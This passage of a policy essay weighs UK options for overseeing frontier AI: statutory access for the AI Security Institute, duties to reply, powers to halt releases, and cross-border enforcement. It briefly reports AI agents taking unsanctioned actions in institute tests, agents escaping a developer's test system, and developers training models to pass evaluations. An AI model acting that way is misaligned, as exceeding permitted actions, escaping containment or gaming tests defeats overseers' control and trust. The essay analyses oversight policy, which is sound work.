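4. Too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
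8. Too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights
9. Inadequate rules on liability and compensation
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The MPs recommend ways to fill every gap, including targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. They want the state to have legal powers to gain access and to stop, where it now relies on goodwill. They argue that decisions about how much risk is tolerable "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and do not propose giving them to the institute's scientists. The whaling commission separated findings from choices in the same way, with scientists making the estimates and the Commission voting.

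The order of the list also makes sense, because an official with the power to halt a model needs some idea of what would justify a halt, and no British law currently provides one. Without a standard, the argument over what justifies a halt would begin only when the power was first used, with a developer's product on hold until it was settled.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI and data research group, had made a similar case on 13 July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when someone identifies a harm. The group considers the AI Security Institute technically excellent but cut off from regulatory action. Under this plan, the testers would have a regulator to report to and would not need regulatory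 powers themselves.

Ministers have so far neither committed to legislation nor ruled it out. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs on 8 July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. He also noted that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) described this as defending the voluntary system without ruling out a law. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". News emerged the next day that the White House had asked developers to withhold models from the institute.

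That dispute weakened the July argument. By 12 October, Narayan (2026) was telling Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that weeks of talks with developers and the American government had been held to "retain access", including at the United Nations and at a gathering in Scotland hosted by the King. The talks succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But an evaluator that needs so much diplomacy to keep its access cannot count on having it next time. A statutory right would have given ministers a legal claim on the companies but not on the American government.

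In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He said that early laws to protect children in factories during the Industrial Revolution achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate with four inspectors. He used this example to argue that expertise matters as much as legislation. It also supports his critics, because the 1833 Act let inspectors enter a mill without the owner's permission, while the AI Security Institute has more than a hundred experts but no equivalent right.

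The closest Britain has to a binding rule is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets it far more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and punish them if they refuse. On that reading, the law could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model and so depended on the developer as a critical supplier.

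After a consultation with industry, secondary legislation will specify what developers must hand over, which the amendment itself does not do. In mid-November the institute's access still depended on developers' goodwill.

Others want ministers to go further, or at least to reach a decision. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers have called for emergency powers, including a "kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems. Breese (2026) finds in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government is struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

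The MPs behind these proposals are advisers too. They cannot make ministers adopt a recommendation, but the government is expected to answer a select committee's report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate AI regulation, states that the government has two months to respond. Ministers have the same two months to answer the business committee, until 18 January 2027. A similar rule for responding to the AI Security Institute's findings would be familiar in Westminster and would not require creating a regulator first.

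Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest relying less on early access. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and they think it could become the industry standard. The institute could also help define requirements for how firms test AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. Buyers would enforce these requirements by choosing certified testers. This would give the institute influence that no foreign government could interrupt, but it would do little about a dangerous model that nobody outside the developer had yet seen.

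### The case against binding power

Opponents of a veto have several good arguments, some of which apply even if a regulator holds the veto and the evaluator only advises the regulator.

Companies and ministers would fight over a test result that could stop a product. The yearly arguments after 1974 over how to class whale stocks were similar. A company facing a billion-pound delay would hire experts to attack the test, lobby over who runs the institute, and train its model to pass. Ministers might also put pressure on testers, to help a favoured company or to look tough. Evaluators already face some of this pressure, but a veto would increase it.

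Binding power could also end the cooperation that testing now depends on. A developer that invites an evaluator in today gets free or cheap advice on flaws it would want to fix anyway. If the evaluator could block the model, the company's lawyers would decide what it saw, and engineers would be less willing to mention a worry in conversation. American law addresses this problem in transport by barring the use of the safety board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. That protection encourages candour, but the board can also order people to produce evidence when they are not candid. A law that compelled access to AI models would reduce the damage from lost goodwill, but it probably could not replace everything that a willing engineer volunteers.

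If evaluators could stop releases, weak tests would lead them to block safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. An evaluator that blocks every flagged model stops 17, more than half of them safe. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 8 dangerous models would have done. Under a duty to reply, developers of the 9 safe models could show good evidence and go ahead, but developers of the 8 dangerous ones could also go ahead if they ignored the warning.

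The real numbers are unknown, and experts disagree on what to look for. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Deciding what to test is also a practical problem. According to eWEEK, a mandatory test could cover only the underlying model, or the same model working as an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection. The two can behave very differently, and a customer may add tools that no tester tried.

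Delaying a release can also harm people. Narayan reported in October that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. Smith adds that OpenAI's tools had just helped to uncover a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. If attackers already have a comparable model, for instance one with freely available weights, withholding a new one from defenders could leave the public less safe. This is a reason to decide quickly and give defenders early access, but not to approve every release.

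Developers might also avoid countries with strict rules. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so a binding power to block releases can't explain its 7 per cent. Companies may have been worried about other laws, such as data protection, or may simply have launched at home first. The extra 4 percentage points in the EU are a better guide to the possible effect of its AI law, though the two markets differ in other ways. Even a small increase in delayed or withheld releases would matter to a country that depends on foreign models.

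Evaluators can make serious mistakes too. In the British institute's tests of 25 to 28 July, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWEEK. Seventeen of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. This was a creditable response, and it was easier for a research body than it would have been for a regulator defending its authority to judge others' safety.

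Finally, critics worry about who would oversee the use of this power. Smith complains that the October amendment arrived at the last substantive stage of the bill, leaving Parliament little time to examine a very broad power. A government that could halt any model could also favour a domestic firm or punish a company it disliked. Narrow legal grounds, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would limit such abuse. Keeping the testers separate from the official who signs the order would also limit it, because the official would then have to overrule or misrepresent a published finding to abuse the power.

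These objections are strong reasons not to give evaluators themselves a veto, but much weaker reasons to deny them a right to access or a right to a reply. A duty to reply would not delay the release of a safe model, and a developer that gave a weak reason for rejecting advice would be embarrassed but would not break the law. The objections also do not show that developers should make the final decision on every risk. Suppose a company finished a model that it could not repair, and an evaluator had good evidence that the model could help kill large numbers of people. The danger would remain even if the company argued well for refusing the evaluator's advice. Someone who does not profit from the release should then be able to stop it, at least for long enough to check the evidence.

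### When a binding decision does not bind

A legally binding decision may still fail to control the people it is aimed at. The whaling Commission's catch limits were formally binding, but governments escaped them by objecting in time and could have escaped limits set by the scientists in the same way.

An AI developer cannot lodge an objection to a British or European law, but it can avoid the law's effects in other ways. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, and the business committee describes them as outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". A British order could keep a model from British customers, but the company could still sell it everywhere else. If the company had published the weights, the order would do even less, because people could keep running copies they had already downloaded.

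Rules are harder to escape when they cover a large market. A developer that leaves the EU gives up a market of about 450 million people, a much greater loss than the Antarctic fleets suffered from an objection. The United States has even more power over its own companies, as the export ban on Anthropic's models showed in the summer of 2026. Several governments acting together could block more of the ways to avoid the rules, and the committee wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a convention on AI safety in 2027. The whaling treaty shows that if joining such a convention is worthwhile only because leaving is easy, the rules will hold only until they become burdensome.

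A power over release would also miss much of what went wrong in 2026. Narayan told Parliament that all of the summer's reported incidents arose in testing or development environments. They included the escape of agents from OpenAI's test system, and none depended on a model being on sale. The power also would not cover a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research. A law covering these cases would have to apply to developers before they had anything to sell, which is why the committee lists internal use as a separate gap.

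Access rights and duties to reply are easier to enforce across borders than powers to stop. A company might abandon a national market if staying there meant shelving its best model. It would have much less reason to leave if it only had to explain in public why it disagreed with a test result, or let an evaluator repeat the test.
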